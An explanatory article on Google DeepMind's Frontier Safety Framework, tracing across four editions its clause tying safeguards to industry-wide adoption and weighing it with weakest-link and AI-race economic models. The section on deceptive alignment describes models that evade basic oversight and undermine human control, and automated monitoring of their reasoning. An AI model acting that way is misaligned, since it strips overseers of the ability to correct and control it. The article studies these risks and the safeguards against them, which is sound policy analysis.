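# Google DeepMind's conditioning of safeguards on industry-wide adoption

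## What the framework is and how it decides on safeguards

The Frontier Safety Framework is Google's published set of rules for deciding whether its most capable AI models are safe enough to release and what protection they need first. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, published the first edition in May 2024 and has revised it three times. The rules cover the most severe harms, such as help with a biological weapon or a major cyber attack. Google deals with other risks under its general AI Principles. Since February 2025, the framework has also included the position that some safeguards protect society only if all relevant developers provide similar ones.

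Many AI companies now have a document of this kind, usually called a frontier safety framework or frontier safety policy. "Frontier" models are those at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the policies of twelve developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. One common element is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and need new safeguards.

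Companies publish these documents partly because they promised to be open. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, Google signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Fortune (2025) reported that signatories pledged to be public about how they carry out safety evaluations, except where disclosure would increase risk or expose sensitive commercial details. Laws have since added pressure to publish. METR (2025) based its template framework for developers mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and also on SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier AI. Anthropic and OpenAI have written separate documents to meet their legal duties, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a staff member of the research institute GovAI. Google appears to use a single document to meet both its voluntary commitments and its legal duties.

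Google also had the wider industry in mind from the start. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) said they hoped sharing the company's approach would help developers agree on standards for testing future models.

### The four editions

Google DeepMind lists four editions on its website.

| Edition | Date | Main contents or changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | Capability levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research |
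| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Exploratory warning levels for deceptive reasoning; first passage on other developers' safeguards |
| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | A capability level for harmful manipulation; safety reviews for some uses inside Google |
| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | A lower tier of thresholds; stronger recommended security for misuse risks; a glossary |

Version 3.1 was still the newest on 23 September 2026, according to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI capability* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) still uses that version's structure, with separate assessments for the main thresholds and for the lower tier that version 3.1 added.

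### From capability level to response plan

The procedure in the current edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) begins with critical capability levels, which are levels of ability at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google sets each level by identifying the main foreseeable ways a model could cause such harm and the minimum abilities it would need. For example, a model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. The technical word for such help is "uplift", and for misuse risks Google measures it against a world without generative AI.

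The framework has five critical capability levels. Three concern misuse: weapons of the kinds just described, cyber attacks, and manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour. The other two concern models that greatly speed up or automate AI research, because AI could then advance faster than society's ability to manage the risks. Version 3.1 also has lower levels, called tracked capability levels, for harm that is "significant but not severe". Google applies a lighter form of the same process to models at these levels. The GovAI commentary welcomes this earlier layer but objects that Google has not explained where significant harm from weapons ends and severe harm begins.

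Google runs "early warning evaluations" to find out whether a model is close to a level. It makes a full assessment before it first releases a new model outside the company. It makes another for a later version if the model's abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier judgement that the risk was acceptable. Small trials with trusted outsiders can go ahead without a full assessment if the responsible body inside Google accepts the risk. A model often performs worse on its own than in a product built around it, so the testers try to give it suitable software tools and extra computing time. For the two AI-research levels, Google also looks at how much its models have sped up its own work, because it thinks no outside group is likely to put much more effort into achieving such a speed-up than Google does.

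Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical capability level to give itself time to prepare. If progress is fast, the next model may reach the critical level before Google has run its next full assessment.

Google reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had reached the alert threshold for cyber attacks but not the critical level. According to its model card (a short public document on a model's tests and limits), excerpted on the website ConductAtlas, the model had stronger cyber abilities than its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, which had also reached the alert threshold. Google said it continued to apply safeguards in this area.

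Once a model crosses an alert threshold, Google estimates how close it is to the critical level, consulting outside experts "as needed", and draws up a response plan. Most plans consist mainly of safeguards. If Google DeepMind judges that the risk remains acceptable and that the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. Google does not commit to a fixed list of safeguards in advance, and may wait until a model reaches a capability level to choose specific measures based on the threats at that time. This leaves much to later judgement, including about what the rest of the industry is doing.

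### Security mitigations and deployment mitigations

Google sorts its safeguards into two groups. The first, security mitigations, stops people from stealing, leaking or altering a model's weights, which are the numbers it learns in training. One example is strict control over which employees can access the weights. Anyone who obtains them can run the model on their own machines and remove any safeguards its developer trained into it.

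Deployment mitigations stop a model in use from causing harm. For example, Google may monitor conversations for attempts to get help with a weapon and close the accounts responsible. It may also train the model to refuse dangerous requests, check users' identities, and pay outsiders who find ways around the safeguards. For misuse risks, Google requires these measures only when it releases a model outside the company. For risks from AI research, it also requires them when its own staff use a model in high-risk ways, such as to automate research or build internal security systems.

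Other companies' conduct affects the two groups in different ways. If Gemini refuses to help someone plan a cyber attack, that person can turn to a rival's model only if the rival has released one of similar ability with weaker safeguards. For theft, a rival's unreleased models matter too. Strong security at Google does little to keep a dangerous ability from a determined thief who can steal an equally capable model from a less careful laboratory, or download one if a developer offers it.

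For security, Google grades the protection it recommends on a scale from the research institute RAND. Each level on the scale stands for a kind of attacker that a company should be able to keep out, and higher numbers mean more capable attackers. Google DeepMind adopts RAND's goals for each level without binding itself to RAND's list of concrete measures. It recommends these minimum levels for the whole frontier AI field:

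| Critical capability level | What the model does | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons uplift | Helps people with low to medium resources cause severe additional harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Level 2+ |
| Cyber uplift | Gives enough help with high-impact cyber attacks to cause severe additional harm | Level 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Systematically and substantially changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe additional harm | Level 2+ |
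| AI research acceleration | Has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Level 3 |
| AI research automation | Can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Level 4 |

Google added level 2+ to the scale by extending RAND's level 2 to protect against insiders and well-funded, non-state outside groups. The extra measures may include background checks on staff with sensitive access, mock attacks by skilled teams and a round-the-clock response service. At level 3, Google may add controls that prevent anyone from gaining access alone. At level 4, it may also isolate the weights and strengthen its data centres.

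These grades already balance safety against innovation and access. Google accepts, for example, that powerful states might want to steal a model that is very good at cyber attacks. It still recommends only level 2+, arguing that defenders can also automate their work and that stricter security would slow innovation. When Dragan and colleagues introduced the first edition, they acknowledged that stronger safeguards of either kind may slow innovation and leave fewer people with access to what the models can do. A company that accepts these drawbacks has a commercial reason to care whether its rivals accept them too.

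### Who judges the remaining risk

After choosing safeguards, Google assesses the risk that remains. It tests how often the model refuses dangerous requests and how well it withstands jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. It considers how widely it plans to release the model, since a small private trial may carry much less risk than a public launch. It also looks at how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and at what other companies' public models can do.

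If the model has reached a critical capability level, Google must add a safety case, a written argument that the safeguards have reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. A safety case for cyber misuse might use test results on refusals and jailbreaks to argue that attackers are unlikely to get past the safeguards, and conclude that release would add little to the likelihood of serious harm. A reviewer can then challenge any step in the argument, for instance by showing that the testers used weaker jailbreaks than real attackers would. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, announced that Google would also review safety cases before large-scale internal use of models at the advanced AI-research levels.

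Google gives the final decision to "the appropriate governance function", which must find the remaining risk acceptable before a release can go ahead. Google does not identify this body. The GovAI commentary criticises the governance section as thin because it leaves out who makes which decision, who can block a release, and what happens when internal teams disagree.

In 2026, Google planned to move a responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to the part of the company that handles lobbying and public policy, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Some employees feared that the team would lose independence and become less able to spot risks in new models. Because Google has not named the body that accepts risk, outsiders cannot tell from the framework whether the move affected that body.

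The framework also sets no numerical limit on how much risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective, and it wants safeguards to be proportionate to the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". This is not unusual. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies on how well they define the risk they will tolerate, and none reached 25%. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. When a company has no fixed limit, a comparison with its rivals can have more influence on the decision.

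Google monitors models after they are approved and released, and may revise their safeguards and safety cases as incidents come to light. If a model at a critical capability level poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, Google aims to inform the relevant government authorities where this would help safety.

### Public goods, collective action and marginal risk

A public good is something people benefit from whether or not they have paid for it, and one person's use leaves no less of it for others. A street lamp lights the pavement for everyone who walks by, including the neighbour who refused to contribute. Such goods tend to be in short supply when payment is voluntary, because each person can hope that somebody else will pay.

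In a collective-action problem, everyone would gain if all took on a burden, but each has reason not to take it on alone. For example, if every household in a cockroach-infested block of flats pays for treatment, the insects disappear, but a household that pays by itself will soon have them back from next door.

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models already pose. If five shops on a street already sell crowbars, a sixth will hardly affect the number of burglaries, even if many burglars use crowbars. The first shop in town to sell them would have a larger effect.

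To decide whether a model has reached a critical capability level for misuse, Google compares it with a world without generative AI, so a rival's release does not affect the result. Google may then consider the models people can already use when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A model can therefore reach a critical capability level and still add little marginal risk if a competitor already offers the same help with weaker safeguards.

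## What the framework says about the rest of the industry

In the first edition of the framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind did not make its safeguards depend on other companies and mentioned the industry only as a starting point. The lowest of its five security grades consisted of industry-standard measures such as multi-factor authentication, and the higher grades went further. The second of its four grades of deployment mitigations called for "prevailing industry safeguards" against the specific danger, where appropriate.

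In that edition, Google also said that if a model came near a critical capability level before the right safeguards were ready, it would put deployment or development on hold, or add protocols such as more precise tests, so that no model reached the level without appropriate security. It attached no condition about competitors. But Google left for later work the decision about which grade of protection each capability level needed, so the first edition contained few specific safeguards that Google could have made conditional on anything.

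Version 2.0, published in February 2025, filled much of that gap. It recommended a security level for each critical capability level for misuse, as the minimum that the whole frontier AI field should apply. It also added several statements about why the rest of the field mattered, some of which are still in the framework.

| Statement | 1.0 (May 2024) | 2.0 (Feb 2025) | 3.0 (Sept 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
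|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some safeguards protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google's own adoption may depend on what those organisations do | No | Yes | No | No |
| These safeguards are recommendations for the industry collectively | No | Yes | No | No |
| The recommended security levels have limited social utility unless the whole field applies them | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
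| The whole field must take on security level 4 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dealing with deceptive AI requires safeguards on all systems with critical capabilities | No | Yes | No | No |

### The industry clause in version 2.0

The industry clause is a short passage in the framework's overview. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind calls the safety of frontier AI "a global public good" and states that "certain mitigations" lose much of their social value unless developers apply them broadly to AI systems that reach critical capabilities. It describes these mitigations as "recommendations for the industry collectively".

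The framework says that Google's adoption of the measures would be effective in reducing the risk to society only if "all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". It also says that Google's adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

A company can accept the claim about effectiveness without deciding what it will do itself. A farmer may believe that vaccinating one herd won't stop a disease if the neighbours don't vaccinate theirs, and may still vaccinate to set an example or to be ready when the neighbours join in. Google went further in version 2.0 and warned that it might not act unless others did.

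The warning was also broader than the claim about effectiveness, which concerned only "certain mitigations". The warning applied to "the protocols described in this Framework", which include testing models for dangerous abilities, drawing up response plans and telling governments about serious unmitigated risks. Google can learn what its own model can do by testing it, whether or not other companies run similar tests. Google may not have meant to make its testing conditional on its rivals' behaviour, but the wording of the warning did not exclude testing.

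The word "may" also left the consequences open. Google did not explain how many companies would have to fall short, for how long, or which protocols it would then drop or weaken. Version 2.0 named three internal councils that could approve response plans, and one of them, the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, was also to periodically review how the company carried out the framework. Google did not ask any of them to judge whether other developers had adopted similar protocols. Readers could see from the sentence that Google's adoption might be conditional, but had no way to tell from it whether the condition had been met.

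### The explanation in February 2025

*Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's announcement of the new edition, explained part of this reasoning. It described the security of advanced AI as "a shared responsibility of all leading developers" and called it a collective-action problem. According to the announcement, protecting model weights has much less social value if only one company does it well than if the whole field does.

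The announcement said that version 2.0 recommended especially high security levels for models able to speed up or automate AI research, because the uncontrolled spread of such abilities could make it much harder for society to manage the pace of AI development and adapt to it. Google DeepMind added that this security would take time to build. It therefore urged all frontier developers to work together on stronger security and to move faster towards common industry standards.

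This explanation was narrower than the industry clause because the announcement applied the collective-action argument only to security mitigations. It described the new procedure for deployment mitigations without suggesting that the procedure's value depended on other companies. It made clear that Google wanted every developer to improve its security, but omitted the warning that Google's own adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other companies adopted them too.

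Google's public comments that day gave the same impression. In Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025), Tom Lue, Google DeepMind's general counsel and head of governance, argued that because the company was at the forefront of AI capabilities, it also had to be at the forefront of safety. That is a reason for Google to act before others do. Semafor also interviewed Helen King, the company's senior director of responsibility, but the article includes no comment from her or Lue on the conditional wording.

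### The deletion in September 2025

Google DeepMind removed the warning from version 3.0. It kept the claim about effectiveness almost unchanged and ended the sentence there. It also replaced the phrase about recommendations for the industry collectively. In the revised clause, the measures "are most effective when adopted by industry as a whole".

Google made smaller edits in the same direction elsewhere in the overview. Version 2.0 called the protocols Google's "recommended approach" to severe risks and reserved the right to change its "approach and recommendations" over time. Version 3.0 uses only "approach" in both places. These edits make the overview read less like advice to the industry and more like a description of what Google does. Google still says it may change its approach as it learns more, so the overview is not a promise. Google also still recommends minimum security levels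 to the whole field later in the document.

Google DeepMind repeated the revised clause in version 3.1, changing only the spelling of "organisations". The current wording therefore dates from September 2025.

Google has given no public reason for removing the warning. The section of version 3.0 on past updates lists the earlier editions and their dates but does not describe what changed. When Flynn and colleagues announced version 3.0, they summarized its main changes and said in general terms that Google had drawn on its experience with earlier editions and on evolving best practice, but they did not discuss the industry clause. Version 3.1 has a change log, in which Rijo counted six changes, but Google made all six in April 2026. The entry for version 3.0 gives only a date.

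Google may have removed the warning that it might not follow its own protocols because the warning would have been awkward to keep in a document meant to help it meet legal duties. Version 3.0 refers to involving outside parties where this is "required or appropriate", while the previous edition had only "where appropriate". It also adds a regular review of whether the framework is suitable for managing "systemic risk", a term that the European Union's AI law uses. Alternatively, Google may no longer have needed such a broad warning, because version 3.0 has more detailed comparison criteria, under which other companies' models and safeguards can count when Google judges a risk. Both explanations fit the text, but Google has confirmed neither.

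The deletion narrowed what Google openly reserves the right to do. Under version 2.0, Google could have cited the overview to justify setting aside any part of the framework because rivals had no equivalent. Since September 2025, the overview has contained only a claim about how much good Google's safeguards can do without similar measures elsewhere. Google could still use that claim as a reason to do less.

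### Security levels for the whole field

Google DeepMind repeats the claim about effectiveness, in stronger form, beside the recommended security levels. In version 2.0, it wrote that these recommendations would be effective only if the entire frontier AI field applied them, and "of limited social utility if not". Versions 3.0 and 3.1 contain the same wording.

In the overview, Google refers to "certain mitigations" without specifying which. The remark about security is broader and covers every security level that Google recommends, including the lower ones for misuse. It originally stood above a single table that covered weapons, cyber attacks and AI research. When Google moved AI research into a separate section in version 3.0, it added a footnote applying the same caveats there.

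Google has nevertheless raised its recommendations while keeping the remark. In April 2026, it moved the three misuse levels from security level 2 to level 2+, without making the increase conditional on other developers doing the same. In version 3.1, it also states that its own security may commonly exceed the recommended minimum, and that it implements "state-of-the-art security mitigations" using its company-wide security systems. Google thus presents security measures as part of its normal practice even though it says they are of limited use to society if one developer adopts them alone. These statements do not show how well Google actually protects its models. A company also has a commercial reason to guard its weights, which are valuable property.

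The framework's most emphatic wording concerns security level 4, which Google DeepMind recommends for models that can automate AI research. It first made this recommendation in version 2.0, adding that it "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole". Google DeepMind kept that sentence in both later versions, but has no equivalent for level 3, which is for models that only speed up AI research.

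Google's reasons for level 4 explain some of the emphasis. Anyone with unrestricted access to a model that calls for level 4, and enough computing power, might quickly develop AI far more capable than the models at any other critical capability level. Google warns that this could be catastrophic if society had no effective defence against rapidly improving, possibly superhuman systems in hostile hands. Version 3.0 adds that AI systems themselves might also use such access. Google therefore considers these models the most dangerous to have stolen and recommends exceptional security for them, though it accepts that this may have "substantial innovation costs".

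The sentence about level 4 has two plausible readings. It may be an appeal to other developers to adopt the same protection because the danger is so great, or it may be a caveat on Google's own position, since it begins with "but" and comes right after Google recommends the level. Version 2.0 supported the second reading, because its overview warned that Google's adoption might depend on others. Google later deleted that warning, which makes the first reading easier to defend. Still, Google has never said it would adopt level 4 alone, and the comparison criteria allow it to accept weaker security that matches what other developers apply to similar models.

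Google also changed the definition of the capability that calls for level 4. In version 2.0, a model reached this threshold by fully automating AI research and development at a competitive cost. Since version 3.0, Google has judged the threshold by the work of its own research teams, but still describes the protection as a task for the whole field. If Google built such a model first, it would have to decide on costly security before any competitor faced the same decision.

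### The note on deceptive alignment

Version 2.0 also contained a statement about the industry and deceptive alignment, which Google DeepMind defined as the risk that AI systems deliberately undermine human control. The first edition had listed the risk only as future work.

In version 2.0, Google set two warning levels for the risk that a model undermines human control. A model would reach the lower level if it could understand its situation and evade basic oversight well enough that Google could not rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. Google proposed an automated monitor that would check the model's written reasoning for signs of this. At the higher level, a model might undermine control even with the monitor running, and Google had no safeguard ready for this.

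Google added a note that dealing effectively with this risk "requires the application of safeguards to all AI systems reaching critical capabilities". Google considered it important for the industry to adopt strategies against the risk, and offered its own as one possible approach. It did not explain in the note why every system needed safeguards. A likely reason is that an AI system that escapes its developer's control could harm people who have never used it, so Google's monitoring of its own models would not protect the public from another company's model.

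The note applied the idea behind the industry clause to monitoring a model's reasoning, which is a deployment mitigation. The February 2025 announcement had used the collective-action argument only for security. The note's claim was also demanding because it required safeguards on every sufficiently capable system, not just most. Unlike the overview, the note did not suggest that Google might delay its own monitoring until others acted.

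In version 3.0, Google DeepMind removed the note without explanation and made the rest of the section more tentative. It now called the approach "illustrative only" and gave no explicit criteria for accepting the risk at either warning level. It had previously said it believed automated monitoring was an effective safeguard at the lower level, but now described monitoring as "one possible mitigation".

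In version 3.1, Google DeepMind merged the subject with AI research and turned the lower warning level into a tracked capability level, but did not restore the note. Google now assesses the risk periodically once a model reaches this level. If it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable, it applies further safeguards, such as monitoring the model's reasoning.

This change creates a small gap in the industry clause, which concerns models "reaching critical capabilities", because a tracked level is below a critical one. Read literally, the clause no longer covers safeguards for a model that can evade basic oversight but cannot yet greatly speed up AI research. It does cover the two critical levels for AI research, where Google expects the risk from AI acting against its operators to become severe. For models below those levels, the current edition has no equivalent of the earlier statement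 that every developer needs safeguards.

### What the wording leaves undefined

Google has never listed the "certain mitigations" that the industry clause covers. Security mitigations are clearly among them, because Google repeats beside the recommended security levels, and said in the February 2025 announcement, that their value depends on adoption across the field. The old note on deceptive alignment suggests that the clause once also covered monitoring a model for attempts to escape control. Google makes no separate statement of this kind in the framework about the refusals, account bans and identity checks that protect against misuse, though the clause's general wording may still cover them.

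It is equally unclear which organizations count as "relevant organizations". Elsewhere in the framework, Google refers to "the entire frontier AI field" and "industry as a whole", and in the announcement to "all leading developers". These groups could differ considerably. For example, a small company that releases a powerful model for anyone to download might be part of the field but not a leading developer, and a government laboratory outside the industry might have a dangerous model.

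The glossary in version 3.1 does not identify the outside developers whose safeguards matter. It defines frontier models partly by comparison with other Google models, which helps Google decide which of its own models to test. The reference to models with critical capabilities is a better clue, since a developer without such a model has nothing of that kind to protect. On this reading, if only Google had a model that could automate AI research, no other organisation would be relevant, and Google's security would have its full value from the start.

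The meaning of "similar levels of protection" varies with the type of safeguard. For security, the RAND scale provides a rough common measure, but since Google adopts only the scale's goals, two companies could both claim level 3 while protecting their weights in different ways. Deployment mitigations lack even a rough scale. Google replaced the first edition's four grades with one procedure for all critical capability levels in version 2.0. Google has not explained how to compare a company that relies on strict identity checks with one that relies on training its model to refuse.

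The clause is also inconsistent about how much a single exception matters. Google first states that the social value of the measures is "significantly reduced" without broad adoption, which implies that some value remains. It then states that the measures would be effective for society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. If four out of five developers with equally dangerous models guarded their weights well, the first statement implies that they would achieve something, because a thief would have fewer easy targets, but the second implies that the fifth developer's carelessness would prevent effective protection.

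Google does not describe how it would find out what other companies are doing. Refusals are fairly easy to check, because anyone with access to a rival's model can send it dangerous requests and see how it responds. Security is much harder to check from outside, because companies have good reason to hide the details of their defences from thieves. Yet security is where Google has argued most explicitly that the value of its own safeguards depends on everyone else's.

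## The collective-action case for the wording

The argument for the industry clause is that a thief needs to steal only one dangerous model and can target the least careful company. Even if the other companies spend a lot of time and money on security, the public may be little safer.

Google DeepMind relied on this reasoning in February 2025 when it called security a collective-action problem. A defender of the industry clause can add that strong security slows down the company that adopts it, because researchers who cannot easily reach a model's weights run fewer experiments. If a careful company accepts the delay and its rivals don't, it may fall behind and leave less careful companies with the most capable models. The public would then face much the same risk of theft. On this view, Google does better to admit that the measure has to be collective, and to press for common standards, than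 to make a promise it might have to break.

Anthropic reached a similar position a year later. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's revised safety policy of February 2026 opens with measures the whole industry would need to take to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. Anthropic says it will promote these measures but does not commit to taking them alone, although its previous policy presented some of them as its own commitments.

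Writing the condition down has some merit, because people tend to assume that a promise stated without conditions has none. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, readers discussed whether earlier promises to delay a model until its safeguards were ready had applied even if other developers pressed on. One commenter thought it would be odd to read such a promise as lapsing whenever rivals refused to wait. In version 2.0, Google at least warned readers that its commitment was conditional.

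### Five developers and one thief

Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models, and each independently has a 20% chance per year of having its weights stolen. The chance that all five avoid theft in a given year is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance of at least one theft is about 67%.

Suppose strong security would cut a developer's own risk of theft from 20% to 2%. The benefit to society would depend on how many other developers already have strong security.

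| Developers with strong security | Chance of at least one theft in a year | Improvement from the latest developer to act |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | – |
| One | 60% | 7 points |
| Two | 51% | 9 points |
| Three | 40% | 11 points |
| Four | 26% | 14 points |
| Five | 10% | 17 points |

Google lowers the risk by 7 points if it acts first and by 17 points, for the same cost, if it acts last. This is because Google's security changes the outcome only in years when no thief succeeds anywhere else. That happens in 41% of years while the other four developers have weak security, and in 92% once they have all improved it.

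These figures support Google's statement that the value of some safeguards is "significantly reduced" without broad adoption, since Google achieves less than half as much by acting alone. They do not support a literal "only if", because a 60% risk is better than a 67% risk. Google's phrase "effective risk mitigation" can fairly be read as ruling out a 60% risk, though on that reading even four careful developers out of five would not be enough. But a measure that falls well short of solving a problem can still be worth taking. If a theft would be catastrophic, cutting the yearly chance of one by 7 percentage points is a large benefit.

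The argument is stronger when there are more developers. With ten instead of five, the chance of at least one theft starts at 89%, and Google can lower it by only about 2 percentage points on its own.

The collective-action case is weaker if a second theft adds to the harm. In the example, one theft is as bad as five, which may be roughly right for a model that lets its holder race ahead in AI research. This is less plausible for cyber attacks, where two gangs with a stolen model can attack more hospitals than one. If each theft added the same harm, the total would depend on the number of thefts, which would average one a year across the five developers. Google would cut that average to 0.82 by improving its security alone, and its effort would be worth as much as if the others had improved theirs too.

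### When acting alone achieves nothing, and when it achieves everything

The example also assumes that thieves try each developer separately. A patient group might instead study all five and attack only the one with the weakest defences. If the group has a 20% chance of robbing any developer with weak security, the risk to society stays at 20% until the last developer improves. Google would not reduce this risk by acting alone, and neither would the next three developers to act, so "only if" would be literally true in this case.

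For this to happen, the thieves would have to know which developer was the most careless, be able to reach it, and not mind which model they got. Thieves will often fail to meet one of these conditions. An employee who wants to sell weights, for instance, can only take his own employer's. The conditions are most fully met when a developer publishes the weights of an equally dangerous model, since anyone can then download them and Google's security does little to protect the public.

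At the opposite extreme, only Google has a dangerous model. The risk then depends entirely on Google's own security, and Google can lower it from 20% to 2% without anyone's help. The benefit lasts until a rival catches up, but even that delay may be valuable because it gives hospitals, governments and software companies time to prepare.

The industry clause is therefore least persuasive for a company in the lead. If Google is at the forefront of AI capabilities, as its general counsel said in February 2025, it has less reason to wait for others.

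### What economists know about weakest links

In *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer compared three ways in which separate efforts can combine into a public good. Under the ordinary rule, the total is the sum of everyone's contributions. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when several teams look for a vaccine and one success is enough. Under what Hirshleifer named the weakest-link rule, only the smallest contribution counts, so the most careless participant decides the outcome, as in a chain for which each person makes one link.

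Hirshleifer found that the weakest-link rule produces more cooperation than the ordinary rule, under which contributions add up, although one might expect it to produce the least. The best-shot rule produces less than the ordinary rule. When contributions add up, each person can hope to benefit from the work of others without contributing. Nobody can do that under the weakest-link rule, because a person who contributes too little also reduces their own benefit. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested the prediction in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* with players who moved in turn, and their results strongly confirmed it.

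Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the same rules to computer systems. In the weakest-link version, each participant chooses an amount of effort, x, and receives

v × P(lowest effort) − c × x

where P is the chance that the system works, v is what a working system is worth to that participant, and c is the cost of a unit of effort. Nobody gains by doing more than the least active participant. Each therefore matches the lowest effort, up to the most it would choose for its own sake.

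Suppose Google is willing to go up to 10 units of security and a rival up to 6. Any equal level between 0 and 6 is then stable, because neither company gains by moving away from it. That includes the worst case, in which both do nothing because each expects the other to do nothing. But if Google moves first and the rival can see what it has done, Google will choose 6 and the rival will match it. Varian showed that when the companies move in turn, this best level is the only outcome.

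This is a problem for the weakest-link argument for waiting. A visible first step gives others a reason to do more when the weakest link determines the outcome, whereas a generous first step may encourage them to do less when efforts simply add up. If Google believes that the least protected model determines society's risk, it has a reason to strengthen its own protection early and show its rivals that it has done so.

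However, AI developers only partly meet the conditions for this result. A rival cannot easily see how well Google guards its weights. The least willing participant also sets the level for everyone, so in the example Google would gain nothing by going from 6 units to 10. Varian found that weakest-link systems become less reliable as participants with different costs join, because a larger group is likely to include someone for whom effort is very expensive. A new developer with little money and a very capable model would fit that description.

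Another problem is that v covers only the participant's own potential losses. If criminals use stolen weights to attack a hospital, most of the harm falls on people who own no part of the company. A developer that considered only its own losses would adopt much weaker safeguards than the public needs, and so might all of its rivals.

Varian's remedy for weakest-link cases is a legal standard of care. If the system fails, participants that fell short of the standard must pay for the others' losses, and those that met it owe nothing. Making participants pay for every failure, however careful they were, would not generally produce the right level of effort. The standard also shows everyone which of the many stable levels of effort to aim for. This supports Google's call for common industry standards and is a reason to want a regulator or court to enforce them.

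### The danger of falling behind

The defence also depends on the claim that a careful company will lose its place to careless ones. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this pressure, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster.

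A team that adds precautions lowers its own score and may hand victory to someone more reckless. Only the winner's precautions count in this model, so the loser's care does the world no good at all. When no team knows how skilled anyone is, each settles on a safety level of

s = μ / (e × n)

with an upper limit of 1. Here n is the number of teams and μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. The remaining term, e, is "enmity". At 0, a team does not mind who wins. At 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

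If μ and enmity (e) are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and face a 50% chance of disaster, while five teams choose 0.2 and face an 80% chance. If the two teams halve their enmity, they take every precaution and the risk disappears. This is a problem for the defence, because believing that one's rivals are too careless to be allowed to win is a kind of enmity. Each developer can believe this about the others and cite it as a reason to take fewer precautions.

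Armstrong and colleagues also found that the risk can rise from 50% to 67% when both teams know each other's skill, because a leader with a close rival takes fewer precautions. A leader with a big enough advantage can be completely safe and still win. Fear of falling behind is therefore a better excuse for weaker safeguards when the race is close.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simplified race based their choices partly on what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. This is some evidence that a careful company might become less careful if it fell behind, but people playing a game are a limited guide to companies with boards, lawyers and security teams.

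A more recent model, from Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), suggests how large the pressure could be. In it, three laboratories go through a period in which AI speeds up its own development. If they compete, they take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe, but under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario, so they are illustrations, not forecasts.

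Gan calculated how much a month of delay must reduce the accumulated danger before a laboratory will accept it. Laboratories acting together would accept a reduction of 0.25 percentage points, while a competing laboratory would demand 8.3 points. Of those 8.3 points, 0.25 reflect impatience for future profits, 0.5 come from ignoring the harm to other laboratories, and 7.5 come from the hope of winning the commercial prize. If one laboratory slows down alone, the prize remains, its rivals slow down only partly, and society gets only part of the benefit of a common rule.

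Gan also found that safety rules can lose some of their effect if they do not limit speed. When all three laboratories had to devote 25% of their computing power to safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe fell from 75% to 54%. It would have fallen further if the laboratories had not responded by racing harder. Gan applied this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no penalties or speed limit. Gan expects that the audits could reduce risk without slowing the race.

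All this work supports the general claim that restraint by one company is worth less than restraint by all, but it gives weaker support to a caveat about security. Gan's model does not include theft, and its laboratories choose how fast to develop AI. Slowing development would lose them far more of their lead than background checks would. Google has already raised its recommended protection for misuse risks to level 2+ without waiting for others, which suggests that it can manage that level alone. The argument that a company would fall behind by acting alone is much more plausible for level 4, the strictest level Google recommends.

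Researchers also disagree about how much a lead is worth. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) pointed out that companies that enter a market later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and that these advantages often outweigh those of being first. They described their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic cases. If competition in AI has no end point, a company that loses a few months to better security may be able to catch up.

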